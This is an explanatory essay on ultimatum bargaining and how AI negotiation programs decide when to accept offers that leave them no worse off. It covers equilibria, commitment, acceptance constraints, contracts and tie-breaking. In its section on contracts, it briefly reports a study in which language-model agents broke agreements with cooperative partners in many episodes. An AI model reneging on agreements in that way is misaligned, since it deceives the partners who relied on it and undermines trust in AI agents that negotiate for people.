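# Ultimatum bargaining between AI agents and when it is rational to accept a weakly improving offer

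## The ultimatum game and its standard solution

In the ultimatum game, one player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money, and a second player, the responder, accepts or refuses. If the responder accepts, each player gets the proposed share. If she refuses, the game ends and both get nothing. Economists use the game as the simplest model of a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Some AI negotiation programs contain the same step. One program searches for the deal that is best for itself among those that do not lower its partner's value, and the partner accepts because the deal leaves it no worse off. Whether that is a good enough reason to accept depends on many conditions, all of which hold in the standard analysis.

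### Rules and strategies

In an ultimatum game over 10 dollars, the proposer offers the responder x dollars, where x is a whole number from 0 to 10. If the responder accepts, the proposer gets 10 − x and the responder gets x. If the responder refuses, both get 0. Each player tries to maximize their payoff, which the standard treatment equates with money earned. The payoff of 0 after a refusal is called the disagreement payoff, which is what each player gets if there is no deal and nothing further happens.

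A strategy is a complete plan that specifies a player's response to everything they might observe. The proposer's strategy is just a number, so there are 11 of them. The responder must plan a yes or a no for each of the 11 possible offers, including those that are never made, which gives 2¹¹ = 2,048 strategies. Most of them are silly (yes to 3, no to 7). The sensible ones have an acceptance threshold, the smallest offer the responder will take. The main result below depends on the responder's planned answers to offers that are never made.

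### Almost any division can be an equilibrium

A best response is a strategy that earns a player as much as possible against a given strategy of the other player. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, gives the usual justification for predicting an equilibrium: if everyone expected some other pair of strategies, at least one player would prefer to do something else, so the expectation would be wrong. This argument gives a sharp prediction when a game has only one equilibrium, but the ultimatum game has a great many.

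Suppose the responder's threshold is 5 and the proposer offers 5. If the proposer offers more, he keeps less. If he offers less, the responder refuses and he gets 0 instead of 5. So 5 is his best response. The responder gets 5 by accepting, and no other strategy would give her more. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so the equal split is a Nash equilibrium, supported by the responder's threat to refuse anything smaller.

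Any split of the money can be a Nash equilibrium outcome, not just 5 each, as van Damme, Binmore and colleagues (2014) note in *How Werner Güth's ultimatum game shaped our understanding of social behavior*. Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, show how to construct such an equilibrium: pick any division and set the responder's threshold at exactly her share. If her threshold is 10, the proposer offers her the whole pie, and he can't do better because any smaller offer also leaves him with nothing. There is also an equilibrium with no deal, in which the proposer offers 0 and the responder would refuse anything below 10. By the standard of Nash equilibrium, then, a responder who holds out for half is not irrational.

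### Backward induction

As long as the proposer offers 5, the responder never has to carry out her threat to refuse anything less. If he offers 4 instead, she must choose between 4 dollars and nothing. Refusing would leave them both worse off, and there is no later round in which she could benefit from having refused. If she only cares about money, she will accept, so a proposer who understands this has no reason to fear her threat.

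Reinhard Selten turned this objection into a stricter solution concept in 1965. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, every player's choice has to be best at every point of the game, including points that play never reaches. A subgame is the rest of the game from some point on. Here, each possible offer starts a subgame with one move, the responder's answer. In a game with a fixed end, backward induction finds these equilibria by solving the last decision first, then working back through the earlier ones. The textbook chapter *Extensive Games with Perfect Information* (Osborne, 2004) works through the ultimatum game this way. With whole dollars, the steps are as follows.

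1. Start with the responder's answer. For every offer x from 1 to 10, yes earns x and no earns 0, so she says yes. At x = 0 both answers earn 0, and either is best.
2. That leaves only two of her 2,048 plans: accept everything, or accept everything except 0.
3. Now step back to the proposer. Against a responder who accepts everything, his best offer is 0, and he keeps 10. Against one who refuses only 0, an offer of 0 earns him nothing, 1 earns him 9, 2 earns him 8, and so on down, so he offers 1.

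There are therefore two subgame-perfect equilibria, with splits of 10–0 and 9–1. In Osborne's version, the proposer can offer any fraction of a cent, and only the 10–0 split is an equilibrium. If the responder refuses only an offer of zero, the proposer has no best offer, because he can always keep more by halving any positive offer.

Güth and Kocher also derive the lopsided result without using subgames, by eliminating weakly dominated strategies. One strategy weakly dominates another if it never does worse and sometimes does better. For example, "accept everything" weakly dominates "refuse anything below 5". The two earn the same at offers of 0 and at offers of 5 or more, but the second earns nothing at offers of 1, 2, 3 and 4, which the first accepts. Once the responder's dominated strategies are removed, the proposer's best response to those that remain is to offer at most one dollar.

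In this solution, the right to refuse is worth very little to the responder. Osborne compares the game with two variants. In the dictator game, the responder has no move and receives whatever the proposer gives. In the impunity game, she can refuse, but she then loses her share while the proposer still keeps his 10 − x. The subgame-perfect offer is 0 in both variants, so the power to destroy the entire pie gains the responder at most a dollar.

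### Ultimatums and the power to commit

The study of ultimatums predates the laboratory game and began with the question of how to make a final offer credible. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, describes a buyer who values a house at 20,000 dollars and wants to pay 16,000. He can say "16,000 and no more" without being bound by it, and the seller knows this. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he forfeits 5,000 if he pays more than 16,000. At a price of 17,000, he would gain 3,000 on the house but lose 5,000 on the bet. He is now better off refusing to go higher, so the seller can only accept 16,000 or not sell to him. Schelling then imagines a culture in which the words "cross my heart" are absolutely binding. Whoever makes the first firm offer there wins, because the other side must choose between that offer and nothing.

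An appendix to Schelling (1980), a reissue of the 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, describes a game still closer to the modern one. Two players may divide 100 dollars if their recorded offers are compatible when a bell rings at midnight. If the room has a turnstile that lets a player leave but not return, and a departing player's last offer stays on record, the first player to leave with an offer the other knows about wins. The player still in the room can only accept that offer or get nothing.

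Harsanyi (1961), in *On the rationality postulates underlying the theory of cooperative games*, used the name "ultimatum games" for bargaining in which one side can commit itself in advance to a specific demand, with a heavy penalty for backing down. He concluded that a player with that power should demand as much as the situation allows. A footnote in the paper, replying to Schelling's criticism, was Harsanyi's first published sign of interest in noncooperative games, in which players cannot simply assume that agreements are binding. Myerson traces a good part of later game theory to this exchange. Selten also credited Schelling with showing how much depends on the ability to make firm commitments.

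This history helps explain why the responder's threat fails. The rules of the ultimatum game let only the proposer commit. If the responder could make Schelling's bet, so that she had to forfeit 10 dollars to a third party for accepting less than 9, an offer of 8 would be worth −2 to her and she would do better to refuse it. The proposer, working backwards as before, would then offer 9. Her original threat failed only because she had no way to bind herself before the offer arrived. Schelling's caveats also apply to her commitment, which works only if the proposer can see it and no one can buy off the third party.

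The first experiment came later, after a workshop in 1977 gave Werner Güth 1,000 German marks to run it. He wanted the simplest strategic model of bargaining he could find. *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, 1982) reports that some responders turned down real money.

### Dividing the gains from a sale

The ultimatum game has the same structure as a much more common problem, dividing the gains from a trade. *Ultimatum Game* (Yudkowsky, 2016) uses the example of a used car in a town with one seller and one buyer. The car is worth 5,000 dollars to the seller and 8,000 to the buyer, so a sale creates 3,000 dollars of value. The price determines how they divide that value. At 5,001 dollars the seller gains one dollar, and at 7,999 she gains 2,999. If they can't agree on a price, neither gains anything.

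If the buyer credibly refuses to pay more than 5,300, the seller must either accept 300 of the 3,000 gain or the whole gain is lost, as with a responder offered 1 dollar out of 10. Yudkowsky says a real sale is more complicated because the seller can make a counteroffer and both parties may care about their reputations. He thinks the ultimatum game is a better model when there are no competing offers, as when a union that can shut down a company bargains over wages.

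Unlike a responder in the 10-dollar game, who gets nothing by refusing, a seller who refuses keeps a car worth 5,000 dollars to her, so she has to compare any price with that figure. A legislature likewise has to compare a proposal with the existing law. Osborne describes a committee that proposes changes to a law under a "closed rule", which lets the legislature accept the proposal or keep the existing law, but not amend the proposal. Suppose policies lie on a line, with the legislature's favorite at 0, the committee's at 10 and the existing law at −4, and each body cares only about distance from its favorite. The legislature will accept anything from −4 to 4, so the committee proposes 4. This moves the law eight units toward the committee's favorite and leaves the legislature exactly as far from its own as before. If the existing law were at −2, the committee could get no further than 2.

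### The simple argument for accepting

A weakly improving offer leaves the responder at least as well off as a stated baseline. The committee's proposal is a weakly improving offer, as is any price of 5,000 dollars or more for the car and every offer in the 10-dollar game, including zero.

Let d be what the responder gets by refusing and u what the offer is worth to her. If u is at least d, she does at least as well by accepting as by refusing. This argument for accepting is the first step of the backward induction above, applied on its own. Yudkowsky presents accepting the 1-dollar offer as the verdict of causal decision theory, the standard academic view that an agent should compare what each act would bring about, because a responder who takes the dollar ends up a dollar richer than one who doesn't. When u equals d, refusing is equally good, so the argument shows only that accepting is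 one of her best responses.

I see no gap in the logic. The only doubts are about whether it fits a given responder's situation, and there are five things to check.

- Does she know what the offer is worth? Everyone knows what 5,300 dollars in cash is. An offer of shares, or of a service next year, is another matter, and a program may have nothing better than a value estimate, an approximation it uses because it cannot compute the true figure.
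- Is the baseline what refusal would actually bring? If a second buyer will turn up tomorrow with 5,600 dollars, the seller who takes 5,300 today has lost 300, even though the price beats the 5,000 that the car is worth to her.
- Does her answer affect anything later? Osborne points out that people mostly deal with each other repeatedly, and that it then pays to punish a paltry offer and to build a reputation for not accepting such offers.
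- Does she care only about her own payoff? Van Damme and colleagues stress that nothing in the axioms of utility theory requires this; selfishness was an extra assumption that the founders of game theory made for convenience. In one of Osborne's exercises each player subtracts from her own money some multiple β of the gap between the two shares. With β = ½, an offer of 2 out of 10 is worth 2 − ½ × 6 = −1 to the responder, while refusal is worth 0. She refuses 2 and accepts 3, and she is maximizing her payoff both times.
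- Can anyone foresee her policy? The comparison of u with d takes the offer as fixed. If the proposer knows beforehand how she will answer, her acceptance policy helps to determine which offer she gets, and a policy of accepting everything attracts the smallest. It can do damage even earlier than that. In what Osborne calls the holdup game, the responder first chooses how hard to work on the pie. Say that a little effort costs her 1 dollar and makes a pie of 10, while a lot of effort costs her 2 and makes a pie of 30. She knows she will accept anything, so she expects none of either pie and makes the small one. She ends up at −1, and the proposer gets 10. If both knew that she was bound to refuse less than half, she would make the large pie and come out with 13, and the proposer would have 15.

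## How AI negotiation systems search for an offer the partner will accept

Some negotiation programs use the simple argument for accepting as a fixed rule. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (Benac, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces a family of games in which a partner accepts any deal that does not lower its value. The games were motivated by climate conferences and humanitarian negotiations, where agreements develop through many small bargains between a few parties at a time.

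### The game

Each player has a list of actions it could commit to, such as financing a package or granting access to a port. Each item starts at 0, and a deal can permanently change it to 1. Together, the lists make up the commitment state, C.

Players value goals rather than the commitments themselves, and each goal requires certain commitments, often from several players. Each player assigns its own value to every goal, and that value can be negative. Suppose a goal requires four commitments and the players have made two of them. If the goal is linear, it is half satisfied, so it is worth 10 to a player who values it at 20 and −4 to a player who values it at −8. If it is all-or-nothing, it is worth 0 to both until all four commitments are made.

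A player's payoff is the sum of what all the goals are worth to it after the last turn. Players receive nothing before then, so a mid-game deal only changes what they can expect at the end. Each player knows how much the others value each goal, sees every commitment, and cares only about its own final payoff. Benac and colleagues chose these strong assumptions to isolate the problem of how to value a half-finished agreement.

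### One turn

The players propose in a fixed rotation, and each proposes the same number of times. The proposer picks a partner and works out an offer, which the partner accepts or rejects.

The program picks the partner using Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations and keeps a tally of the results. In each trial, the program starts from the current position and chooses a partner, favoring those who have done well for the proposer in earlier trials and those it has rarely tried. It computes the best offer to that partner, applies the deal if there is one, and does the same for the next proposer. When it reaches a position where some partner is still untried, it tries that partner, scores the resulting position, and adds the score to the tally of every choice made in that trial. After a set number of trials, the proposer approaches the partner tried most often.

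The system can choose its offer by checking every possible deal instead of sampling, provided it has a value for each resulting position. This is feasible because each of the two players can make only a limited number of new commitments per turn. Benac and colleagues set this limit because the negotiation experts they consulted said that a real meeting usually produces only a few. In their experiments with generated games, the limit was two. A player with five open commitments can then add none, one or two of them in 1 + 5 + 10 = 16 ways, so two such players have 16 × 16 = 256 possible deals, counting the empty one.

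### The offer problem

Let V_proposer(C) and V_partner(C) be the two parties' continuation values, the final payoffs they can expect from state C if everyone plays the rest of the game in their own interest. Let Δ be the new commitments in a possible deal, so that C + Δ is the state after it. The proposer looks for the Δ that solves

maximize V_proposer(C + Δ) subject to V_partner(C + Δ) ≥ V_partner(C)

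among the deals that respect the cap. The inequality is the acceptance constraint. It requires "at least as much", so a deal that gives the partner nothing passes. Beyond that point the partner's value has no influence on the choice. A partner that does gain has been lucky, in that the best deal for the proposer happened to be good for the partner as well.

The formula leaves V_partner(C) ambiguous. It has to be the partner's value of reaching the next turn without a deal, because the partner's value at the start of the current turn would already include the effect of the offer the proposer is about to make.

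### The exact solver

For small games, Benac and colleagues make this comparison explicit by computing the true values with a short recursive program. Given a position, the program takes the following steps.

1. If no turns are left, return the payoff that each player gets from the commitments in force.
2. Otherwise, look up whose turn it is to propose.
3. Work out what happens if this turn passes without a deal. The commitments stay the same, the game moves on one turn, and the program calls itself on that position. The answer, V_rej, is a list with one value for each player.
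4. Take V_rej as the best result so far.
5. Go through the possible partners. For each one, start again from V_rej and list every deal that the cap allows.
6. For each deal, enter the new commitments, move on one turn, and call the program again. The answer is another list of values, V_new.
7. Check the partner's value. If it is lower in V_new than in V_rej, discard the deal.
8. Check the proposer's value. If it is strictly higher in V_new than in the best result so far with this partner, V_new becomes the new best.
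9. Once all the deals with a partner have had their turn, compare the best of them with the best result overall, and keep whichever is better for the proposer.
10. After the last partner, return the best result overall.

This is backward induction, as in the 10-dollar game, but with many turns and many possible partners. On the last turn, V_rej is the value of the existing commitments. One turn earlier, it also includes the value of whatever deal the players will make on the last turn. Suppose the existing commitments are worth 1 to the partner, and next turn it will be the proposer and can make a deal worth another 2 to it. Its entry in V_rej is 3, so an offer that leaves it with 2 fails the test even though 2 is more than it has now.

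Steps 7 and 8 check only two entries in the list. In a game with ten players, the other eight have no say, and a deal can pass both tests while making all of them worse off.

The solver quickly becomes too slow as games grow. Ten players with two commitments each have 2²⁰ possible commitment states, about a million, and with five commitments each they have 2⁵⁰, more than a thousand trillion. In larger games the program therefore replaces V with an estimate, so the quality of both the offer and the partner's answer depends on the estimate's accuracy.

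### Three possible deals

Suppose that, without a deal this turn, the proposer can expect 4 and the partner 3. Three deals are possible.

| | Proposer's value | Partner's value | Partner's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 4 | 3 | – |
| Deal A | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| Deal B | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Deal C | 15 | −1 | −4 |

If the solver checks deal B first, B becomes the best deal so far, because the partner's 5 is at least 3 and the proposer's 9 is more than 4. Deal A then replaces B, because the partner's 3 is still at least 3 and the proposer's 12 is more than 9. Deal C would be best for the proposer, but it fails step 7 because it leaves the partner with −1. The solver returns (12, 3). The proposer gains 8 and the partner gains nothing, which corresponds to the 10–0 split in the ultimatum game.

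If the partner must instead gain at least 1, deal A fails because it gives the partner 3 rather than the required 4, and the search picks B. The partner gains 2, more than the minimum, because deals are made of whole commitments and can't be adjusted to give it exactly 1. The proposer's gain falls from 8 to 5, and the pair's combined total falls from 15 to 14. If the required gain were 3, no deal would pass and they would stay at (4, 3), a total of only 7.

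### An offer that fails never goes out

In this protocol, the same values determine both what the proposer offers and how the partner answers, so the partner makes no decision of its own and accepts any offer the proposer makes. If the search finds no acceptable offer, the proposer makes none, and the game continues with the commitments unchanged. Benac and colleagues write that the partner "rejects" in this case, although it has received no offer.

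An empty deal always satisfies the constraint because it changes nothing, so a "rejection" means there was no acceptable offer that also made the proposer better off. Many rejections in a run are therefore a sign that the pairs had little to trade. They aren't evidence of hard bargaining, because the protocol gives the partner only one plan, which is to accept anything that isn't below its baseline. The responder in the 10-dollar game had 2,048 plans to choose from.

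The proposers' forecasts use the same rule. When the solver calculates what a partner could get by refusing, it assumes that every later partner will also accept an offer that is no better for them than refusing. Rotating the proposer role reduces the effect of this assumption, because each player proposes equally often.

### Higher thresholds

The search works just as well if the partner demands more than its baseline. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) poses nearly the same problem for contracts between a customer and a supplier. The partner commits to accepting any contract worth at least η to it, and the proposer finds the best one for itself among those contracts. The two must also be very likely to be able to fulfill the contract, since prices can change and goods can spoil.

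With the three deals above, the partner ends up with deal C if η is at most −1, A if η is above −1 and at most 3, and B if η is above 3 and at most 5. If η is above 5, there is no deal. The partner's payoff therefore depends on the η it sets, provided it can commit to that value. Schelling made the same point with his example of the buyer and his bet.

This version assumes that both parties reveal all they know. For parties who keep their information private, Sajja and colleagues use a target that starts high and falls toward the outside option as the deadline approaches. Suppose the partner's outside option is 3, its opening target is 5, and the target falls in a straight line over ten rounds. In round 5 the target is 4, so the partner turns down deal A but accepts deal B. It accepts A, which gains it nothing over its outside option, only in round 10, when the target reaches 3 and there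 is no time left to get a better deal.

*Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) describes a bargaining program whose acceptance threshold falls toward a hard floor, slowly at first and then quickly. A variant can accept an offer between the floor and the threshold if closing now is worth at least as much as continuing. It bases its estimate of the value of continuing on the midpoint between the current offer and its own last offer.

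### Offers that the partner can turn down

A proposer that can't compute the partner's values has to allow for rejection. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), when a program names a price, the other side can accept, make a counteroffer or walk away, and the program has to weigh all three possibilities. Suppose the program would gain 10 if the price were accepted, which has a 30 percent chance of happening. The other side has a 20 percent chance of walking away, which leaves the program with 0, and a 50 percent chance of making a counteroffer, after which the program can expect 6. The expected value of naming that price is then 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.5 × 6 = 6. In the protocol of Benac and colleagues, the partner is certain to accept every offer the proposer makes.

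The system in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searches without any acceptance constraint. Before each move, a language model drafts several candidates, usually five. A second model plays the opponent, imitating its behavior in earlier negotiations, and the program simulates the rest of the negotiation for each candidate. It then sends the candidate that earned its own side the most in simulation. The opponent's interests affect this choice only because a failed deal leaves both sides with 0, so the program discards a greedy price if the simulated opponent refuses it.

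If the simulated opponent accepts too easily, though, the program proposes the greedy price and the real opponent may refuse. Liu and colleagues deliberately accept some of this risk by instructing the opponent model to lean toward favorable answers when it is unsure, so that the program experiments and learns from the replies in later rounds. They also prove that, with rewards scaled from 0 to 1, the simulated value of a plan is off by at most the sum of the opponent model's errors over the opponent's remaining turns. An error of 0.05 on each of five turns gives a limit of 0.25, which could easily be the difference between a good offer and a bad one.

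### Mutual benefit as a training penalty

In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) let each agent decide whether to accept, and use training to steer the agents toward proposals that benefit everyone. Each step of their Markov Commitment Game has three stages. First, each agent proposes an action for itself. Then all the agents see the joint plan, and each decides whether to commit to it. Finally, they act. If everyone has committed, the plan binds them, and if anyone has declined, each agent acts as it likes. No agent makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer for the whole plan, because each proposes only its own part.

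In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents get −1 each if both cooperate and −2 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. Without a binding plan, each agent does better by defecting whatever the other does, so refusing a plan leaves both with −2. A plan in which both cooperate gives each agent 1 more than refusal would, but a plan in which only the first agent cooperates gives that agent −3, which is 1 less than refusal would.

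During training, the penalty is the sum of every agent's loss from a joint plan compared with acting independently, multiplied by a constant λ. Setting λ to 0 removes the penalty. One agent's gain doesn't offset another's loss, so the lopsided plan above incurs a penalty of λ × 1 even though it would improve the total from −4 to −3. The penalty affects how both agents learn to propose.

The penalty makes harmful proposals rarer but, unlike the acceptance constraint, does not rule them out, so the agents still need to be able to refuse. Each agent learned to reject a plan in which it cooperated while the other defected, though it would have accepted one with the roles reversed. Both came to propose cooperation and commit to it almost every time. In a game where agents contribute to a common pool, those trained with the penalty agreed on more than 99 percent of joint plans, in groups of up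 to ten.

Another game from Zhu and colleagues shows how much the length of the plan matters. In each round, either one player gets 2 and the other gets −1, or both get 0, so no one-round plan can pass a test of mutual benefit. If the players take turns getting the 2, each gains 1 every two rounds, or 8 over 16 rounds. The agents found this solution only after Zhu and colleagues let them commit to several rounds at once. A partner that applied the test only to the next round would be right to refuse a round in which it gets −1, but it would forgo the gain of 8.

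### Paying for agreement: formal contracts

In some situations, no set of actions is good for everyone, and the only way to get agreement is to compensate those who would lose out. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) simulated an ambulance stuck behind slower cars at a merge. Each moment of delay penalized the ambulance by 100 and a car by 1. Letting the ambulance through is best overall, but no car gains by waiting. A search for commitments that leave every car no worse off would find nothing unless the ambulance had something else to offer.

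A formal contract is a rule that moves reward from one agent to another depending on what they do. One agent proposes it as a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and any agent can veto it. Suppose two agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma get −1 each if both cooperate and −2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. A contract that transfers 1.5 from the defector to the cooperator leaves both with −1.5 in that case. Each agent then does better by cooperating, getting −1 instead of −1.5 if the other cooperates and −1.5 instead of −2 if the other defects. Both therefore cooperate and get −1. Without the contract they would both defect and get −2, so both have reason to accept it.

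The proposer can do better by adding a payment for signing to the contract. If the other agent has to pay the proposer 1 when it signs, the proposer ends up with −1 + 1 = 0 and the other agent with −1 − 1 = −2, the same as it would get by refusing. Christoffersen and colleagues prove that, with a rich enough choice of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the highest possible total reward and the proposer takes the entire gain. They call this result clearly unfair in some uses, and say that a designer who wants a fairer division may have to limit the payments, which could lower the total reward.

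The proof assumes a single proposer. If several agents can propose, one may use its contract to steer the game into a position where it gets more by refusing the next contract, which can lower the total payoff. The protocol of Benac and colleagues rotates the proposer and has no payments, so this theorem does not guarantee that its deals produce the best joint outcome.

The results depended heavily on which contracts the agents could propose. Christoffersen and colleagues designed a simple type of contract by hand for each game, so the agents only had to choose the size of the payment. Their agents reached full cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. When Zhu and colleagues ran the same training method without a contract designed for the game, the agents found no contract that both would accept, and both defected.

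Language models can write the contract themselves. In *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), six models from 2024 and 2025 proposed payment contracts in four social dilemmas, voted on the proposals, and then accepted or refused the winner. On a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates), the models averaged 0.07 without contracts and 0.80 with them. Cooperation was not guaranteed in theory, because refusing every contract and defecting is also an equilibrium of the game.

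The proposer's advantage was much less visible when models could talk first. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models cross a board where they needed each other's colored chips. On some boards, only one player could reach the goal alone, so that stronger player had little to lose by refusing. When the models could negotiate code-enforced contracts about who would supply the chips for which square, the weaker player's reward rose by 68 percent and the stronger player's did not change significantly. In about half of these contracts, each player covered the same number of squares.

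Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models failed to spot deals their position would have allowed. The results for another type of contract, which transfers points at the end, fit that explanation. When the stronger player used a take-it-or-leave-it tactic with this type, the contract favored it by an average of 7.4 points out of a possible 20.

All these schemes enforce the agreement automatically, as does the rule that a 1 never turns back into a 0. Without enforcement, a partner has to judge whether the other side will keep its word. In the supplier game of Sajja and colleagues, which had no enforcement, language-model agents broke their agreements with cooperative partners in 16 to 90 percent of episodes. Instructing the agents to keep their agreements, or adding institutional incentives, reduced this to between 2.8 and 13.1 percent, though the agents then earned considerably less. If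 the proposer keeps its side of deal B only half the time and the partner gets 0 otherwise, the deal is worth 2.5 to the partner, which is less than the 3 it gets by refusing.

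## Offers that leave the responder no better off

A responder that accepts any deal that does not leave it worse off will also accept one that leaves it no better off. The simple argument for accepting does not settle this case, because the responder gets the same payoff either way. Game theorists usually assume that it accepts anyway, for reasons that concern the proposer rather than the responder.

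### Why the standard solution needs a yes at zero

In the whole-dollar game, the proposer offers 0 or 1 depending on how the responder would answer an offer of 0. The responder can also randomize, as Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham point out in *Subgame Perfect Application*. If she accepts an offer of 0 with probability q, offering 0 earns the proposer 10q on average, while offering 1 earns him 9 for certain. He therefore offers 0 if q is above 0.9, even if she would refuse it almost one time in ten, and offers 1 if q is below 0.9.

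Suppose the two agents are splitting $10 and the responder accepts an offer of 0 with probability q. If the smallest unit is a cent, the proposer can offer one cent, which she is sure to accept, and keep $9.99, so he offers 0 only if q is at least 0.999. If the smallest unit is c dollars, q has to be at least 1 − c/10, which approaches 1 as c shrinks.

In the continuous game, q, the probability that the responder accepts an offer of zero, must be exactly 1. If q is any lower, the proposer does better with a small enough positive offer than with zero, and better still with an even smaller positive offer, so it has no best choice. The single equilibrium that Osborne finds therefore depends on the responder always accepting zero.

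None of this gives the responder a reason to accept an offer of zero. A real proposer whose offer of zero was refused would just offer a cent. *Ultimatum Game Uniqueness Proof*, from the online course Game Theory 101, proves that the continuous game has only one solution. From then on, the course assumes that indifferent players accept, to avoid repeating the mathematics. This shortcut is harmless in a lecture, but a programmer who copies it into an acceptance policy is deciding for the responder that it will accept offers that leave it no better off.

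In his lecture slides *Bargaining*, Battigalli (2023) separates the convention from rationality more sharply. In his model, a refusal leads to another round, and shares come in multiples of 1/k. Ties can produce several subgame-perfect equilibria, but their offers differ by at most 1/k, and in all of them the responder accepts the first offer, even if indifferent. He then applies a weaker standard, strong rationalizability, which requires only that players be rational and keep believing in each other's rationality as long as the moves allow. Under that standard, an indifferent responder may refuse, which delays the deal.

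A difference of one unit is trivial if the unit is a cent, but not if it is a large share of the total. In one of Osborne's exercises, two people divide two identical, indivisible objects. If the responder accepts every offer, the proposer keeps both objects. If she refuses only an offer of nothing, he has to give her one, so half the total depends on whether she would accept nothing. Deals made of whole commitments also can't be divided finely.

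### Weak dominance and mistakes

Weak dominance rules out a threat to refuse 4 dollars, but it doesn't determine whether the responder should accept an offer of 0. "Accept everything" and "accept everything except 0" earn the responder the same amount against every possible offer, so neither dominates the other.

Selten's trembling-hand perfection is a stricter test. It keeps an equilibrium only if the players' strategies are still best when everyone has a tiny chance of making any move by mistake, as those chances shrink to zero. Suppose the responder gives the wrong answer one time in a hundred. If she means to accept everything, an offer of 0 earns the proposer 9.90 and an offer of 1 earns him 8.91, so he still offers 0. If she means to refuse only 0, the two offers earn him 0.10 and 8.91, so he still offers 1. The proposer also makes mistakes, so he will sometimes offer 4 by accident,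 and she would lose money by planning to refuse it. But she gains nothing by accepting an offer of 0, even an accidental one, so both equilibria survive.

Mistakes can break a tie if the game continues after the responder's answer. Suppose a tied deal would use up a commitment that she could otherwise trade next turn, and there is a 1 percent chance that the next proposer will mistakenly give her 2 more for it than she would otherwise get. Refusing is then worth 0.02 more than accepting. If the next proposer might instead forget to make an offer she was counting on, that is a reason to accept.

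### Paying to remove the tie

The proposer can avoid the question by adding a small margin. If he thinks the responder accepts zero with probability q, a margin of m that guarantees acceptance is worth paying whenever 10 − m is more than 10q. At q = 0.95, that means any such margin under 50 cents.

In another of Osborne's exercises, one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece, and the outcome can depend on how the chooser breaks a tie. Suppose the cake is half chocolate and half vanilla, the chooser cares only about size, and the cutter likes chocolate far better. In equilibrium, the cutter divides the cake between the flavors and the chooser takes the vanilla, although the pieces are the same size and she has no reason to prefer it. If he moved a crumb of chocolate to the vanilla side, that piece would be larger and she would have a reason to take it.

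In *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources*, Endriss, Maudet and colleagues (2006) study software agents that trade indivisible items. In one version, payments are allowed and every agent affected by a deal must end up strictly better off. For example, an agent that values an item at 4 can sell it for 5.5 to an agent that values it at 7, which leaves each of them 1.5 better off. Endriss and colleagues prove that suitable payments exist exactly when a deal raises the total value, since the parties can always split the increase equally. No agent has to accept a deal that leaves it no better off, and any sequence of deals that meet this requirement ends at the highest possible total value.

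When the agents can't transfer money, the smallest available improvement for the responder may be a quite different deal. In the three-deal example, requiring a gain of 1 for the responder reduced the proposer's payoff by 3.

### Cooperative rationality

Endriss and colleagues relax the rule for agents that cannot pay each other, calling a deal cooperatively rational if no agent's utility falls and at least one agent's rises. The proposer could be the only agent that gains, while the others' utility stays the same.

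The convergence theorem for cooperatively rational deals assumes a finite set of agents and a finite set of indivisible items, where each agent cares only about the items it holds. Any sequence of such deals eventually ends in a Pareto optimal allocation, meaning no other allocation would make one agent better off without making another worse off.

1. Every such deal raises the sum of the agents' utilities, because at least one rises and none falls.
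2. The agents can therefore never return to an earlier allocation, and there are only finitely many, so the deals must stop. Three agents with two items have 3² = 9 possible allocations, which allows eight deals at most.
3. If the deals stopped at an allocation that was not Pareto optimal, some other allocation would be better for one agent and no worse for the rest. Moving to it would be another cooperatively rational deal, so the deals had not stopped after all.

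Step 3 fails if every agent insists on a strict gain. An agent may hold an item that is worthless to it but worth 7 to another agent with nothing to give in return. Handing the item over leaves the first agent no better or worse off, and if it refuses, the item is wasted. This is the strongest argument for accepting a tie, but it appeals to the good of the group. It would persuade someone who designs all the agents, or a responder who cares at least slightly about the others, but it gives a purely selfish responder no reason to accept or refuse.

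The theorem also does not guarantee the highest total value. If an item is worth 4 to its owner and 7 to someone else, and there is no money to compensate the owner, the owner keeps it, because giving it up would leave them worse off. That allocation is Pareto optimal even though transferring the item would raise the total value.

The theorem also requires that agents be free to make deals of any size. Suppose three agents each hold an item that they value at 1, and each wants the next agent's item, which they value at 2, while the third item is worth 0 to them. No two of them can make a cooperatively rational deal, because whoever gives up an item to the agent that wants it gets back something worthless or nothing. A three-way rotation would double everyone's utility. Benac and colleagues allow only deals between pairs, and in their game a commitment can also harm players outside the pair,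 so the theorem does not apply to it.

### Why ties can go in circles

Suppose one agent has a red pen and another has a blue pen, and neither cares which one it has. If a deal only has to leave neither agent worse off, they can swap pens back and forth forever. Requiring each deal to also make at least one agent better off prevents this, because their total utility then rises with every deal, so they can't return to an earlier allocation.

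Irreversible commitments prevent an endless series of deals in a different way. In the game of Benac and colleagues, every deal that changes anything uses up at least one open commitment, so ten players with five commitments each can make at most 50 such deals, even if no one gains from any of them. The drawback is that a player who accepts a tie because of a bad estimate cannot undo the commitment, whereas the pen traders can reverse a swap they regret.

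When two deals are equally good for the proposer, Benac and colleagues' exact solver keeps the one it checked first. For example, if both deals are worth 12 to the proposer but one gives the partner 3 and the other gives 6, the partner's payoff depends only on that order. The solver could break such ties in the partner's favor without lowering the proposer's payoff.

One value estimate for larger games assumes that a player will eventually achieve every goal it likes. A new commitment can then lower the player's estimated value or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. A program that uses this estimate therefore makes deals only if it can propose offers that leave its own estimated value unchanged.

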